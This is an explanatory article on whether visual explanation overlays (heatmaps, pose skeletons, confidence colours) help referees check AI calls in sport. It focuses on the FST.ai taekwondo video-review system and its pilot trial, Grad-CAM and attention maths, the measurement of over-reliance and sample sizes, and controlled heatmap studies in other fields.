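# Do visual explanation overlays help people check AI calls in fast sport?

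## What reviewers are shown, and how to tell whether it helps

Many sports let officials check a decision on video, and some now add a computer system that follows the ball or the athletes and produces its own decision or recommendation, such as "offside" or "valid head kick". That output is an AI call, and the person who checks it, whether a referee, judge, umpire or coach, is the reviewer. Some systems also draw graphics, called overlays, on or beside the video to show what the AI call is based on. An overlay might be a patch of colour, a skeleton over an athlete's body, a line across the pitch or a computer-drawn ball path. Developers generally present overlays as a way to make AI calls easier to check. Overlays may do that, but they may also make a call more convincing whether or not it is right, and the two effects can be hard for an observer to tell apart.

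A video review in taekwondo shows the difficulty. An athlete spins and kicks at the opponent's head in about half a second, and the judges give no points. The athlete's coach raises a card to ask for a replay, which the rules allow here because the headgear has no sensors, and a review jury watches the video. World Taekwondo, the sport's international federation, changed its scoring in January 2026. Its *Amendment Proposal to the WT Competition Rules and Interpretations* now gives six points for a turning kick to the head, provided it lands with "a proper level of impact".

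Shariatmadar and Osman (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Precision in Sport Taekwondo*, describe FST.ai, a system they designed for this moment. In their worked example, the software analyzes half a second of video (30 frames) and returns "turning head kick" with 91.7% confidence. It then infers contact from two measurements. The foot slowed from 4.1 to 0.6 metres per second within 0.033 seconds, and the box the software draws around the foot overlapped the box around the head by 36%, above the required minimum of 30%. The designers want the jury to receive this recommendation within five seconds and make the final decision.

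*FST.ai 2.0* (Shariatmadar, Osman and colleagues, 2025) presents a later version that adds the overlay. Colour on the video marks the regions that weighed most in the AI call. The ankle, knee and hip light up if their movement fits a scoring kick, an arrow traces the path of the foot, and shading shows the system's confidence: green above 0.9, yellow from 0.7 to 0.9, and red below that. For the kick in the example, the jury would see green shading, a bright patch near the helmet, and a skeleton with its foot at head height, and would have a few seconds to review them. None of these graphics shows directly whether the foot struck the head or how hard, which is what the jury has to decide.

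### Four kinds of overlay

The coloured patch is a heatmap, also called a saliency map. Software produces it by working out how strongly each region of the image affected the AI call. According to Müller's (2024) review of 68 user studies, *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, the main limit is that a heatmap shows where the AI is attending but not what it does with the information there. In the taekwondo case, a bright patch over the foot and helmet fits "valid kick" and "near miss" equally well, since a system would have to examine the same small area to reach either answer. A heatmap can still expose a call based on the wrong part of the image. If the colour is on the referee's sleeve or an advertising board, the reviewer has good reason to doubt the call.

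A pose overlay is a skeleton of estimated joint positions, sometimes labelled with the angles between limbs. Aulton, Wakili and colleagues (2025) note in *The Application of Deep Learning Human Pose Estimation in Sport* that the technique "only estimates joint locations" and cannot yet match the fixed-point tracking of laboratory motion capture. Fast limbs, hidden limbs and several people in the frame can all make the estimates worse, and a head kick in a close exchange combines all three. The video may also miss the moment of contact, because at 60 frames per second a foot moving at 4.1 metres per second travels almost seven centimetres between frames.

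Even a perfect skeleton would not show the force of contact. It consists of points and sticks, with no sole of the foot or helmet padding. FST.ai infers impact from a sudden slowing of the foot. This is reasonable but sometimes wrong, because a foot also slows when the leg reaches full stretch or meets a raised forearm. In the view from one camera, a foot can also overlap a head while passing well in front of it. The skeleton gives a jury a clearer picture of where the limbs probably were, but it does not measure impact, and the jury has to judge whether there was a "proper level of impact".

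A measuring line marks a position on the image so that the reviewer can compare two things against it, such as an attacker's shoulder and a defender's knee in a football offside review. It shows differences that the eye would miss on a pitch seen at an angle. But the line looks just as exact when the operator or the software has picked the wrong frame or put it on the wrong part of the body, so the reviewer cannot use it to check for those errors.

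A reconstruction goes further and replaces the video with a computer-drawn scene built from tracking data. Examples include the ball paths shown in tennis and cricket and the digital players in offside replays. A reconstruction can show a viewpoint that no camera had, and in cricket it can show the path the ball would have taken if the batter's leg had not stopped it. But the drawing contains only what the tracking supplied, and it looks just as clean when the tracking is bad. Unless the designers draw in a margin of error, the reviewer cannot see how far off the picture might be.

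### When the overlay gives the wrong reasons

All of this assumes that the overlay is faithful, meaning that it correctly reflects how the system reached its call. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They were writing about language systems, but the distinction carries over easily to pictures. A skeleton overlay is faithful if the software judged the kick from those joints, but not if it used the raw image and the designers added the skeleton afterwards because referees like it, however sensible it looks. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because people act on reasons the system didn't use.

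Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly. Researchers use indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes how these tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions about the same explanation. Plausibility is easy to measure. Shariatmadar and colleagues report an 83% overlap between the areas their model weighted and the areas that referees looked at. This is encouraging if the aim is an overlay that referees will find natural, but it is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a heatmap could match the referees' gaze and still misrepresent the model's reasoning.

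Viewers also add reasons of their own. *IRIS* (2023) describes a system that scores figure skating and, in its fuller versions, shows people which segments of the performance it recognised. One participant thought the AI was counting jump rotations and judging the flow after landing, but it did neither. The participant had inferred this from knowledge of the sport, not from anything false in the overlay, and an experienced referee might well do the same with a heatmap over a helmet.

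A faithful overlay should help when the AI makes a wrong call, because it gives the reviewer a chance to see the mistake. The reviewer may still miss it, though, and several of the usual measurements do not capture whether reviewers catch such mistakes.

### Trust, reliance and correct decisions

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) draws on human-factors research to distinguish trust, which is an attitude towards a system, from reliance, which is a choice about what to do. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. After the FST.ai 2.0 pilot at a youth world championship in 2025, 27 referees gave an average trust rating of 4.65 out of 5, which the developers report as 93% trust. This rating measures how the referees felt about the system, but not how often they would have accepted a wrong call from it. Either can be high when the other is low. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in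 *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. A jury with a stopped match and a waiting crowd could easily be in that position.

Researchers measure reliance by what people do with the AI's advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists the common methods. The simplest is to count how often people accept the advice. Another is to count how often they switch from their first answer to the AI's. When the answer is a number, as in gymnastics, researchers can measure how far the person moves toward the AI's. A judge who first gives 8.4, sees an AI score of 8.8 and settles on 8.6 has moved half the way, which is a "weight of advice" of 0.5.

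Counting how often reviewers accept the AI's calls measures their agreement with it, which has no fixed relation to accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct. Measuring accuracy requires some independent knowledge of what happened, which is often the hardest thing to obtain in fast sport. Zhang, Qu and Girard (2025), in *Faster, more accurate?*, ran AI tools on 241 video reviews from the taekwondo competition at the Paris Olympics and found that the AI and the referees differed in only nine. This doesn't show who was right in those nine, or whether both were wrong in some of the other 232. The disagreements were mainly over head strikes with very little contact, where a referee would most want help and where the referees' own verdict is the least reliable standard for judging the AI.

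Speed and confidence should also be recorded separately. Shorter reviews disrupt a match less, but they may result from better evidence or from less checking. A reviewer's confidence in the final decision is useful only if it is higher for correct decisions than for mistaken ones. An overlay that made reviewers more confident in every decision would make it harder for them to recognize their own errors. Finding the AI easy to understand doesn't show that an overlay helps, either. In the *IRIS* study, people who saw the full set of explanations found the AI's scoring easiest to understand, but they agreed with its scores as much as people who saw only the score.

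Reviewers over-rely on AI when they accept its wrong calls and under-rely on it when they reject its right ones. A sport should want reviewers to tell right calls from wrong ones and act accordingly, which Raees and Papangelis, like much of the field, call appropriate reliance. They found 22 experiments that measured it with objective data. Of these, 16 also reported plain decision accuracy, which Raees and Papangelis consider too coarse to measure appropriate reliance. An invented example shows why.

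### A hundred calls

Suppose an AI system makes 100 calls of "valid" or "not valid" and gets 90 right. Reviewers check the calls against the video, once without an overlay and once with it. Because there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong call always corrects it, and rejecting a right call always introduces an error.

| | Without the overlay | With the overlay |
|---|---|---|
| Right AI calls accepted (of 90) | 85 | 89 |
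| Right AI calls rejected (of 90) | 5 | 1 |
| Wrong AI calls accepted (of 10) | 4 | 8 |
| Wrong AI calls rejected (of 10) | 6 | 2 |
| Agreement with the AI (of 100) | 89 | 97 |
| Correct final decisions (of 100) | 91 | 91 |

Reviewers made 91 correct decisions per hundred with or without the overlay, but the overlay changed which calls they got wrong. With it, they kept four right calls they would otherwise have overturned and accepted four wrong calls they would otherwise have caught. Over-reliance doubled, from 40% of the wrong calls to 80%. Reviewers overrode the AI only three times with the overlay, compared with eleven without it, so agreement rose from 89 to 97. A federation that looked only at agreement might announce a success, while one that looked only at accuracy would conclude that the overlay did nothing. The AI alone would have got 90 right, so human review added one correct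 decision per hundred in either condition.

The tie at 91 depends on how often the system is right. If the reviewers' habits stay the same but the system is right only 80 times in 100, they make about 88 correct decisions without the overlay and 83 with it. If the system is right 95 times, they make about 93 without the overlay and 95 with it. A single accuracy figure therefore reflects both the reviewers and the particular mix of calls they saw. This matters in sport because coaches challenge close calls, so the calls that reach review are not a random sample of play. If a system also makes most of its mistakes on close calls, such as the light head contacts on which Zhang and colleagues found that the AI and the referees disagreed, then a test on ordinary clips will make an overlay that encourages acceptance look better than it would in a tournament.

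Reporting results separately for right and wrong AI calls removes most of this problem, since readers can then work out the effect for a system that makes more or fewer mistakes. This requires enough wrong calls. Ten are too few, because a difference between four acceptances and eight could easily be chance. Calls with more than two possible answers need extra care, because rejecting a wrong call does not guarantee a correct decision. For example, a taekwondo jury may rightly refuse six points for a turning kick but award none when the correct score was three.

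### What a fair test has to hold constant

The comparison in the table also requires reviewers to have the same AI calls in both conditions. Developers often compare the whole new system with whatever came before it instead. In the FST.ai 2.0 pilot, average review time fell from 89.7 seconds with ordinary replay to 4.6 seconds with AI assistance, and the share of decisions that the jury overrode fell from a historical 31% to 18%. Shariatmadar and colleagues had no condition in which referees saw the AI call without the graphics, so the call alone may account for all the time saved. Overrides may have dropped because the decisions were better or because the jury checked them less carefully, and we can't tell which from the override rate.

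For this reason, Müller lists AI without explanation among the possible baselines. Müller also cites an earlier review by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that explanations helped people compared with working alone, but not compared with seeing the AI's answer without an explanation. A test of an overlay should therefore use the same clips, AI calls and time limit in both conditions, and change only the graphics. If the green, yellow and red confidence shading appears in one condition, it has to appear in the other, or the experiment tests two things at once.

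The order in which things appear on the screen also matters because of anchoring, a pull towards the first answer or piece of evidence a person sees. A jury that reads "valid head kick" before watching the replay may go looking for the contact. The overlay can have a similar effect without the words. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), a user study, raises the possibility that heatmaps prime people to consider mainly the highlighted features and give less weight to other important ones. In taekwondo, one of those might be a forearm that got in the way just before the foot arrived. Anchoring is one possible cause of over-reliance, but the two are different, since a reviewer anchored by a correct call will make no mistake on that occasion.

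One way to detect such a pull is to ask reviewers for a decision before they see the AI call, and again afterwards. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 worked like this. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the two answers to define over-reliance more strictly, as switching from a correct decision to an incorrect AI call. The looser definition also counts a referee who independently made the same mistake as the AI, even though the AI may have had no influence. The corresponding success is switching from an incorrect decision to a correct AI call.

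Football referees have usually made a first decision on the pitch before any review begins. A taekwondo jury may see the recommendation and the replay together, and pausing to record its own opinion first would use up some of the seconds the system is meant to save. These experiments are also hard to apply to sport because 20 of the 22 used people without expertise in the task. Experienced referees may resist a wrong call better than students would, or they may be quicker to see in a heatmap what experience leads them to expect.

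### Reviewers who may say no, and reviewers who may not

Over-reliance and under-reliance are only meaningful when the reviewer can reject the AI call, as the jury can with FST.ai. Elsewhere, the rules require officials to accept the call, so their agreement rate is 100% whatever they think of the evidence. An overlay then cannot improve the decision at the time, but it can still explain the decision to athletes and spectators or help engineers find a fault afterwards. A fair test would check whether it does those things.

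Taekwondo has both arrangements within one bout. For kicks to the trunk, sensors in the body protector determine whether the contact and impact were sufficient, and World Taekwondo does not allow video review of that finding. For kicks to the head, the 2026 rules let a coach request a replay only if the headgear has no sensors. If the headgear has sensors, the coach must accept the result, and only the centre referee may request a replay, when a kick has reached the head but the system has given no point.

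## Taekwondo: heatmaps and pose overlays in video review

Most video reviews in taekwondo are about kicks to the head. Zhang and colleagues counted 255 reviews over four days at the Paris Olympics, and 210 of them (82%) were about head contact. The quickest review took 47 seconds and others took several minutes. During reviews, the athletes had to stay in the competition area and could not sit down or drink.

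Shariatmadar and Osman developed FST.ai to shorten these stoppages. Their first paper, from July 2025, describes a review at that year's cadet world championships in Fujairah that held up a match for nearly 90 seconds. It took more than 20 seconds for anyone to start the video, and officials gave an unnecessary penalty in the meantime. Assuming 40 matches a day on one court, with three reviews per match at 90 seconds each, they estimate that reviews take up three hours a day. At the Paris rate of about 1.6 reviews per match, the total would still be about an hour and a half. They also argue that juries from different countries interpret the same rule differently, and that software with fixed criteria would reduce this.

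These are good reasons to want a fast AI call, but the overlay is meant to show jurors and coaches why the system made it. Shariatmadar chairs refereeing in Luxembourg, and one co-author of the October 2025 paper on FST.ai 2.0 directs the international federation's sport department. Both know the jury's work first-hand, but they are evaluating their own system.

### From the cameras to a kick label

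The FST.ai 2.0 setup that Shariatmadar and colleagues describe uses two cameras to film the court at 120 frames per second. At the top foot speed that Zhang and colleagues give, 16 metres per second, a foot still travels about 13 centimetres between frames.

Pose-estimation software then finds about 18 joints on the athlete in each frame and records each as a pair of coordinates. The classifier works from these coordinates, treating the joints as points in a graph, with links between neighbouring joints and between the same joint in successive frames. A graph convolutional network repeatedly updates each point by mixing in values from the points linked to it. After one round, the knee's values contain some information about the hip and ankle, and after several rounds they reflect how the whole leg moved over several frames. The last stage turns the result into probabilities, which in the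 developers' small example are 0.80 for "valid head kick" and 0.15 and 0.05 for two alternatives.

The developers trained the system on more than 1,200 hours of competition video. Annotators had marked each technique, whether the contact could score, and what the referee decided, so the network learned what past referees rewarded. This became a problem in 2026, when World Taekwondo began requiring a proper level of impact. Before then, a permitted technique only had to reach the head. A light touch that annotators rightly marked as scoring in 2024 may not score now, but the skeleton and heatmap would look the same. Zhang and colleagues had adjusted their own AI in the opposite direction, instructing it to count even slight contact from the toes after it rejected four head strikes that the Paris judges had allowed.

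FST.ai 2.0 also estimates how uncertain each call is. It runs the same kick through the network several times, switching off a random part of it each time, and checks how much the answers vary. In the developers' example, the leading answer gets probabilities of 0.60, 0.65 and 0.50 over three runs. The average, 0.583, would appear as red on the overlay. A second estimate covers noise in the data, such as a blurred foot.

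### Computing the heatmap

The coloured patch comes from a method called Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping). A convolutional network, the kind Grad-CAM was built for, converts an image into many small grids called feature maps. Each one records how strongly a particular visual pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM weights every feature map by its effect on the AI call and adds them up:

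L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ), where αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Here Aᵏ is the feature map for pattern k, y is the network's score for the call (for example "valid head kick"), and Z is the number of cells in the grid. The weight αₖ is how much, on average, the score would change if the pattern became slightly stronger. ReLU replaces every negative total with zero.

Suppose there are only two patterns. A foot near a helmet has a weight of 1.0, and a raised forearm has a weight of −0.4 because a block makes a valid kick less likely. If the centre cell has a foot strength of 0.8 and a forearm strength of 0.5, its value is 1.0 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the bottom-left cell has strengths of 0.1 and 0.5, the total is −0.1, which ReLU turns into zero. These two results match the corresponding cells in the grid that Shariatmadar and colleagues use as their illustration:

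| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Middle | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Bottom | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The software stretches the grid over the video frame and colours each part according to its value. In my two-pattern version of the example, the forearm counted against the kick, but the colours would not show this to a juror.

The bottom-left cell is blank, just as it would be if it showed only empty mat, and in the centre the forearm only slightly weakens the colour. Grad-CAM leaves out evidence against the call by design, yet in a head-kick review a blocking forearm may be the most important thing in the picture. The designers could show this evidence by adding a second heatmap for "no valid kick".

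The developers also slightly misread their own grid. They say it clearly highlights the top centre and the middle, where they place the opponent's head and the path of the leg. But the top-centre value is only 0.2, half the value at top right and no higher than the value in the bottom-right corner. This is a small mistake in an illustration, but a juror who expects the heatmap to highlight a helmet could easily make it too.

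Real grids are finer than three by three but still coarse compared with the video. In a 14 by 14 grid, a common size, each cell would cover about 137 by 77 pixels of a 1080p frame. Zhang and colleagues selected frames for closer analysis when the foot and helmet were within 10 pixels of each other. At that distance, a touch and a near miss would usually fall in the same cell.

It is also unclear which network the heatmap explains. Shariatmadar and colleagues list components for their trial including a pose estimator, a graph network that detects head kicks from the pose, a module that checks contact zones, and the referees' screen. None of these classifies the kick directly from the image. Engineers can adapt Grad-CAM to a graph network, but it would colour the joints, because the network has no information about the helmet's padding or the background. If a separate image network produced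 the patch over the helmet, the patch explains that network's output and may have little to do with the call.

### Attention over joints and frames

FST.ai 2.0 has another way to show what influenced a call. One version uses a transformer, a type of network that calculates how much information to take from each joint at each moment, using the formula softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. The network compares Q and K, which are lists of numbers, to get a matching score. d is the length of those lists, and V holds the information to pass on. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. If the kicking ankle, the opponent's head and the hip had scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

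The developers chart these weights with joints down the side and frames along the bottom. In their description of a head kick, the kicking foot and the opponent's head have the highest weights from about frame 12 to frame 18. A juror could use this chart to go straight to the right part of the video, which they couldn't do with a single coloured frame. The version for referee training loses that advantage because it averages each joint's weight over the whole clip. An ankle with a weight of 0.6 in one frame and zero in two others averages 0.2, the same as a hip that stays at 0.2 throughout.

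On 300 match segments, the transformer identified actions with 92.4% accuracy, compared with 86.5% for an older type of network. Its attention maps matched the referees' reasons in 78% of ambiguous reviews. But a large attention weight shows only that the network took a lot of information from a joint at one stage. Later stages may make little use of that information, so attention maps need to be tested for faithfulness as much as heatmaps do.

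### Confidence colours and the question of impact

The confidence shading is green above 0.9, red below 0.7 and yellow in between. The developers set these bands by reducing the gap between the model's confidence and that of a consensus of referees, so green means roughly that referees would be sure of the call. A juror would also need to know how often green calls are wrong, but Shariatmadar and colleagues give no error rates by colour.

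Two worked examples in Shariatmadar and Osman's July 2025 paper show how differently jurors might use the display. In the first, the system recommends five points for a turning head kick with 88% confidence, and the jurors reject the recommendation because the contact was insufficient. In the second, the confidence is 89%, and a juror uses the overlay to check that the kick landed above the shoulder, then confirms the score within three seconds. Both calls would be yellow. A skeleton shows the height of a kick well but is a poor guide to contact, so the second juror has checked the height and may not have checked the contact, which was the part in doubt.

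The same paper suggests that, to protect athletes' privacy, juries could use anonymized skeletons and highlighted impact zones and have less need to look at the raw video. But this would take away the jury's view of the forearm, the helmet and the head's reaction to the kick.

A proposal in the October paper deals with impact more directly. It combines pressure and motion sensors with the video, and awards a point automatically only if the lowest plausible impact score and the lowest plausible probability both pass their thresholds. In the developers' example, the plausible impact scores range from 67.0 to 75.6, above the threshold of 65, and the plausible probabilities range from 0.721 to 0.760, above the threshold of 0.70. In a variant, the lowest plausible impact score is 62.1, so the kick goes to human review with a message that the impact fell below the threshold, which the jury can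 compare with the video. The thresholds could be better matched to the overlay's colours, because a kick with a probability of 0.721 would score automatically but be shaded yellow.

### Where the seconds go

A live overlay is useful only if it arrives quickly. The July paper gives an example that takes 60 milliseconds in total: 9 for pose estimation, 43 for classification and 8 for impact detection. FST.ai 2.0 also captures the video and draws the overlay, and its developers report a total delay of less than 300 milliseconds on a powerful graphics processor. On a small computer of the kind a tournament might keep beside the court, they report up to 120 milliseconds per frame. If that computer processed all 60 frames of a half-second kick one after another, it could take 7.2 seconds, longer than the five-second target for getting a recommendation to the jury.

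With the faster machine, computing takes about 0.3 seconds of the average 4.6-second review, so the jurors have 4.3 seconds for everything they do. Playing a half-second kick once at quarter speed takes two seconds, so watching it from both cameras takes four. That leaves almost no time to think or to watch again.

Some of the time saved may come from software jumping to the right moment, rather than from its recommendation or graphics. According to Zhang and colleagues, judges typically watch five to ten seconds of footage to find the strike before they look at it from several angles. Automatic cueing would remove much of that search. A fair trial should therefore include a condition in which the jury gets the clip already cued to the strike, with no AI call and no overlay.

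### The Fujairah trial

Shariatmadar and colleagues tested FST.ai 2.0 on 68 matches from one court at the Fujairah championships, with 27 referees and six jury members. Their main results were:

| Measure | With FST.ai 2.0 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mean review time | 4.6 seconds | 89.7 seconds with ordinary replay |
| Jury overrides | 18% | 31% in 2023–2024 |
| Agreement with jury consensus | 92.7% | None |
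| Referees' trust rating | 4.65 out of 5 | None |
| Computing delay | Under 300 milliseconds | None |

The abstract gives the time saving as 85%, but the main text gives 94.8%, which the times in the table support. Those times differ by 85.1 seconds, so the abstract may have reported seconds as a percentage. The baseline is also at the high end of the 30 to 90 seconds that the July paper gave for ordinary reviews. But cutting even a 30-second review to 4.6 seconds would save about 85%, so the choice of baseline matters less than whether the trial timed real reviews.

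The October paper is inconsistent on that point. Shariatmadar and colleagues describe a simulation, built from their dataset, that ran alongside the official replay system, but elsewhere they describe a deployment that showed overlays to the jury. The July paper uses the same championships as an example of slow reviews. It lists live pilots, starting with non-binding "shadow scoring", as a later stage, but it also mentions early feedback from a pilot. If the official system still decided the matches, FST.ai did not shorten any stoppages, and the jurors using it knew that their answers would not count. People may check less carefully or answer faster under those conditions.

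Besides the trust rating, the developers report that 87% of referees found the assistance valuable or very valuable. No whole number out of 27 rounds to 87%, so a different group of referees must have answered that question. In interviews, referees said they felt more confident about fast exchanges and less affected by pressure from the panel. Some people consulted for the July paper worried about over-reliance, and Shariatmadar and Osman acknowledge this as a reason for training and a gradual introduction.

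The 92.7% figure measures agreement with the jury's consensus. If the jurors saw the AI's call before reaching that consensus, some of the agreement may be due to the AI's influence. Later versions could have a similar problem, because the developers plan to retrain the system on the jury's confirmations and overrides. Any wrong call that a jury accepted would be labelled correct in the training data.

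### Why overrides might fall

It isn't clear what the override figures count. The juries of 2023–2024 had no FST.ai call to reject, so the 31% presumably refers to overturned decisions by the officials on court. If the 18% refers to rejected AI calls, the two percentages measure different things, and the jury and the AI agreed in 82% of reviews. That conflicts with the 92.7% agreement figure unless the two come from different sets of decisions.

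Suppose they do measure the same thing, and that the earlier juries caught every mistake, so that 31 of every 100 decisions they reviewed were wrong. An override rate of 18% could then result from an AI that made 18 mistakes in 100, all of which the jury caught, or from one that made 31, of which the jury missed 13. In the first case the jury has fewer mistakes to correct and, as before, no wrong decision stands. In the second, 13 wrong decisions stand that the earlier juries would have corrected.

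Results may also differ from earlier years because different athletes, referees and coaches produce different disputes, and because coaches may challenge more or less readily. In Paris, 139 challenges succeeded, about 55% of the total. *The impact of the instant video replay session on the contest process*, a study of 156 contests at the same Olympics, found that coaches' requests led to points in 44% of the rounds that had a review. These percentages count different things from the Fujairah figures, but they show how much the result depends on the event and how it is counted.

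Shariatmadar and colleagues link the 42% relative drop in overrides to the system's flagging of ambiguous, low-impact kicks, but no group of jurors received the calls without the flags for comparison. They also report that variation among jurors' decisions fell by 35% with the overlay. Jurors would agree more whether the overlay helped them see the kick correctly or led them all to the same mistake.

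### What an 83% overlap can establish

In a head-kick review, referees look mostly at heads and feet. A program that coloured every head and foot, without judging the kick, might overlap with their gaze nearly as much as the developers' heatmaps did. The developers also used the heatmaps and feedback from referees to adjust the overlay, which could have increased that overlap without changing how the model reached its calls.

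Testing whether an overlay is faithful to the model requires changing the model's input. *Skill Profiling with Attributable Reasoning (SPAR)* (2026), a paper on wearable sensors for boxing, describes perturbation tests as a way to check whether a map reflects what the model relies on or merely looks convincing. For a taekwondo heatmap, engineers could cover the bright area over the helmet, run the clip again and measure how far the confidence falls. They would then repeat the test with an equally large area elsewhere for comparison. For a skeleton, they could remove the highlighted ankle and then a joint that was not highlighted. If removing the highlighted part barely changed the confidence, the overlay would be misleading, even if it matched where the referees looked.

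The 17% that did not overlap may be more useful to a jury. They could include cases where the model relied on something irrelevant and cases where it detected something the referees missed. Sorting them by whether the AI call was right would show whether an unexpected heatmap is a useful warning. Controlled studies in other fields have tested whether people notice such warnings.

### How large a proper test would be

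Suppose jurors accept 40% of wrong calls without the overlay, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 60% with it. With a two-sided 5% significance test and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the number of wrong calls needed in each condition is:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² / 0.2² ≈ 97

The 0.5 is the average of the two acceptance rates. If the AI is wrong in 7.3% of reviews, which is its rate of disagreement with the jury in the trial, then 97 wrong calls would require about 1,330 ordinary reviews per condition. Larger effects need fewer reviews and smaller ones need many more:

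| Rise in wrong calls accepted | Wrong calls per condition | Ordinary reviews per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 40% to 80% | 23 | About 315 |
| 40% to 60% | 97 | About 1,330 |
| 40% to 50% | 388 | About 5,300 |

Shariatmadar and colleagues recorded 156 review requests at the championships. At the same error rate, those would include about 11 wrong calls, which is too few to detect even the largest effect in the table.

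The calculation assumes that every decision is independent. If 27 referees each judged the same four wrong calls, they would make 108 decisions, but many referees would make the same mistake on an especially deceptive clip. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between decisions on the same clip, those 108 decisions would provide only about as much information as 30 independent ones. Researchers would do better to use many different clips and show each one to a few referees.

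They could also test referees on a prepared set of calls instead of waiting for mistakes in competition. If one call in five were wrong, including 97 wrong calls would take 485 decisions per condition, or about 18 from each of 27 referees. The test would need some extra decisions because each referee has consistent habits, but it would still be manageable. A higher share of wrong calls would make it shorter, though referees might notice and become more suspicious than they would be at a tournament.

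Finding clips with a known answer would be harder. Five experts examined the nine cases in which Zhang and colleagues' AI disagreed with the Paris referees. They called two AI errors and considered the other seven controversial, because still images could not settle them. Researchers could instead stage kicks, record them with sensors in the headgear and extra high-speed cameras, and withhold those recordings from the referees until afterwards.

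The developers planned to extend their pilot to three to five international events in 2025–2026. No results from those events or federation statements about adopting FST.ai appear to be public. The 2026 rules have reduced the number of live reviews at events with sensor headgear. USA Taekwondo (2026) explains that the centre referee may now request a head-kick replay only after starting a count for a strong kick that did not score. To start the count, the referee must see a sign such as a strong impact, staggering or bleeding. Few of the light touches on which referees and AI disagreed in Paris would meet that standard, so testing how juries handle them will mainly require recorded or staged kicks, or events that still use ordinary headgear.

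## Controlled experiments on heatmaps in other fields

The Fujairah trial could not separate the effect of the heatmap from the effect of the AI call beside it. Researchers in image classification and medicine have separated these effects many times. This is easier for them than for a taekwondo federation because they can usually establish the correct answer, such as a dog's breed or whether a patient is ill.

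Müller searched this literature in February 2024 and collected 68 studies from 52 publications. Each study had to use a real neural network, real heatmaps and images, and had to measure performance, such as how accurately people answered or how often they agreed with the AI. Müller excluded studies of video and studies that only asked whether people trusted or liked the heatmaps. Müller set no minimum quality standard, and only 52.9% of the studies reported a statistical analysis of their performance results.

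Few of the participants resembled referees. At least 61.8% of the studies used laypeople, mostly recruited through an online job site, and another 16.2% gave no details but probably did the same. Only six studies (8.8%) tested experts in the subject of the images.

Forty-seven studies compared heatmaps with no explanation. Heatmaps improved at least one result in 26 studies (55.3%), worsened at least one in 14 (29.8%) and made no difference to at least one in 33 (70.2%). The percentages add up to more than 100% because one study can report several results. If heatmaps made doctors more accurate on diseased eyes, less accurate on healthy ones and no faster on either, the study would count in all three groups. A large benefit throughout a study also counts the same as a small benefit in one condition, so 55.3% is not the chance that a heatmap will help.

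### Judging the AI or judging the image

The results make more sense when grouped by the question people had to answer. In some studies, the question was about the AI, such as which label it would choose, whether it was right, or whether it had learned a faulty rule. In others, it was about the image, such as which bird it showed or whether the patient had a tumour.

When people judged the AI, heatmaps helped mostly where the AI was wrong, and often had no effect or did harm where it was right. When people judged the image, heatmaps helped only where the AI was right. Müller's explanation is that heatmaps can show people judging the AI that it has made a mistake. For people judging the image, heatmaps instead point to the features that determine the answer, which works only if the AI has found those features.

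A taekwondo juror has to decide from the image whether a kick scored. The juror also accepts or rejects an AI call, and Müller concedes that the line between the two tasks is thin. But a juror who notices that the AI relied on the wrong thing still has to work out what happened. If referees behave like the people in these studies, a heatmap will help them most when the AI's call is already correct.

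Even when people judged the AI, heatmaps exposed only some kinds of mistakes. They helped when the AI had used the wrong part of the image, such as the background, but they did not help people understand why it confused two similar species of fox, because it had used much the same features for both. Telling a light touch from a near miss in taekwondo is more like telling the two foxes apart.

### Everyday objects and dog breeds

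In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), 320 laypeople looked at photographs, each with an AI's label and its confidence, and decided whether the label was right. About half the participants checked labels for everyday objects and animals from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and the rest checked labels for dog breeds.

One group saw nothing more. A second group also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, and a third saw a heatmap from extremal perturbation, which searches for the pixels that most increase the AI's confidence. A fourth saw a map of the most noticeable object, drawn by a separate program that had no information about the AI. A fifth saw three photographs that did belong to the category the AI had named.

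Nguyen and colleagues chose equal numbers of right and wrong labels for the ordinary photographs. Their accuracy figures convert into acceptance rates as follows:

| Shown with the label and confidence | Objects: right labels accepted | Objects: wrong labels accepted | Dogs: right labels accepted | Dogs: wrong labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 85.6% | 39.2% | 75.1% | 58.3% |
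| Grad-CAM heatmap | 89.1% | 40.6% | 77.9% | 60.5% |
| Extremal perturbation heatmap | 86.7% | 39.7% | 79.0% | 67.5% |
| Map unrelated to the AI | 83.8% | 39.6% | 71.2% | 53.8% |
| Three example photographs | 89.3% | 36.7% | 79.6% | 67.0% |

For dog images, the extremal perturbation heatmap raised acceptance of correct labels by about four percentage points and of wrong labels by about nine. Grad-CAM changed acceptance much less, and Nguyen and colleagues found no significant difference in overall accuracy between the Grad-CAM group and the group with no heatmap. People shown the map unrelated to the AI accepted the fewest wrong dog labels, apparently because its poor highlighting made them reject more labels, both correct and wrong.

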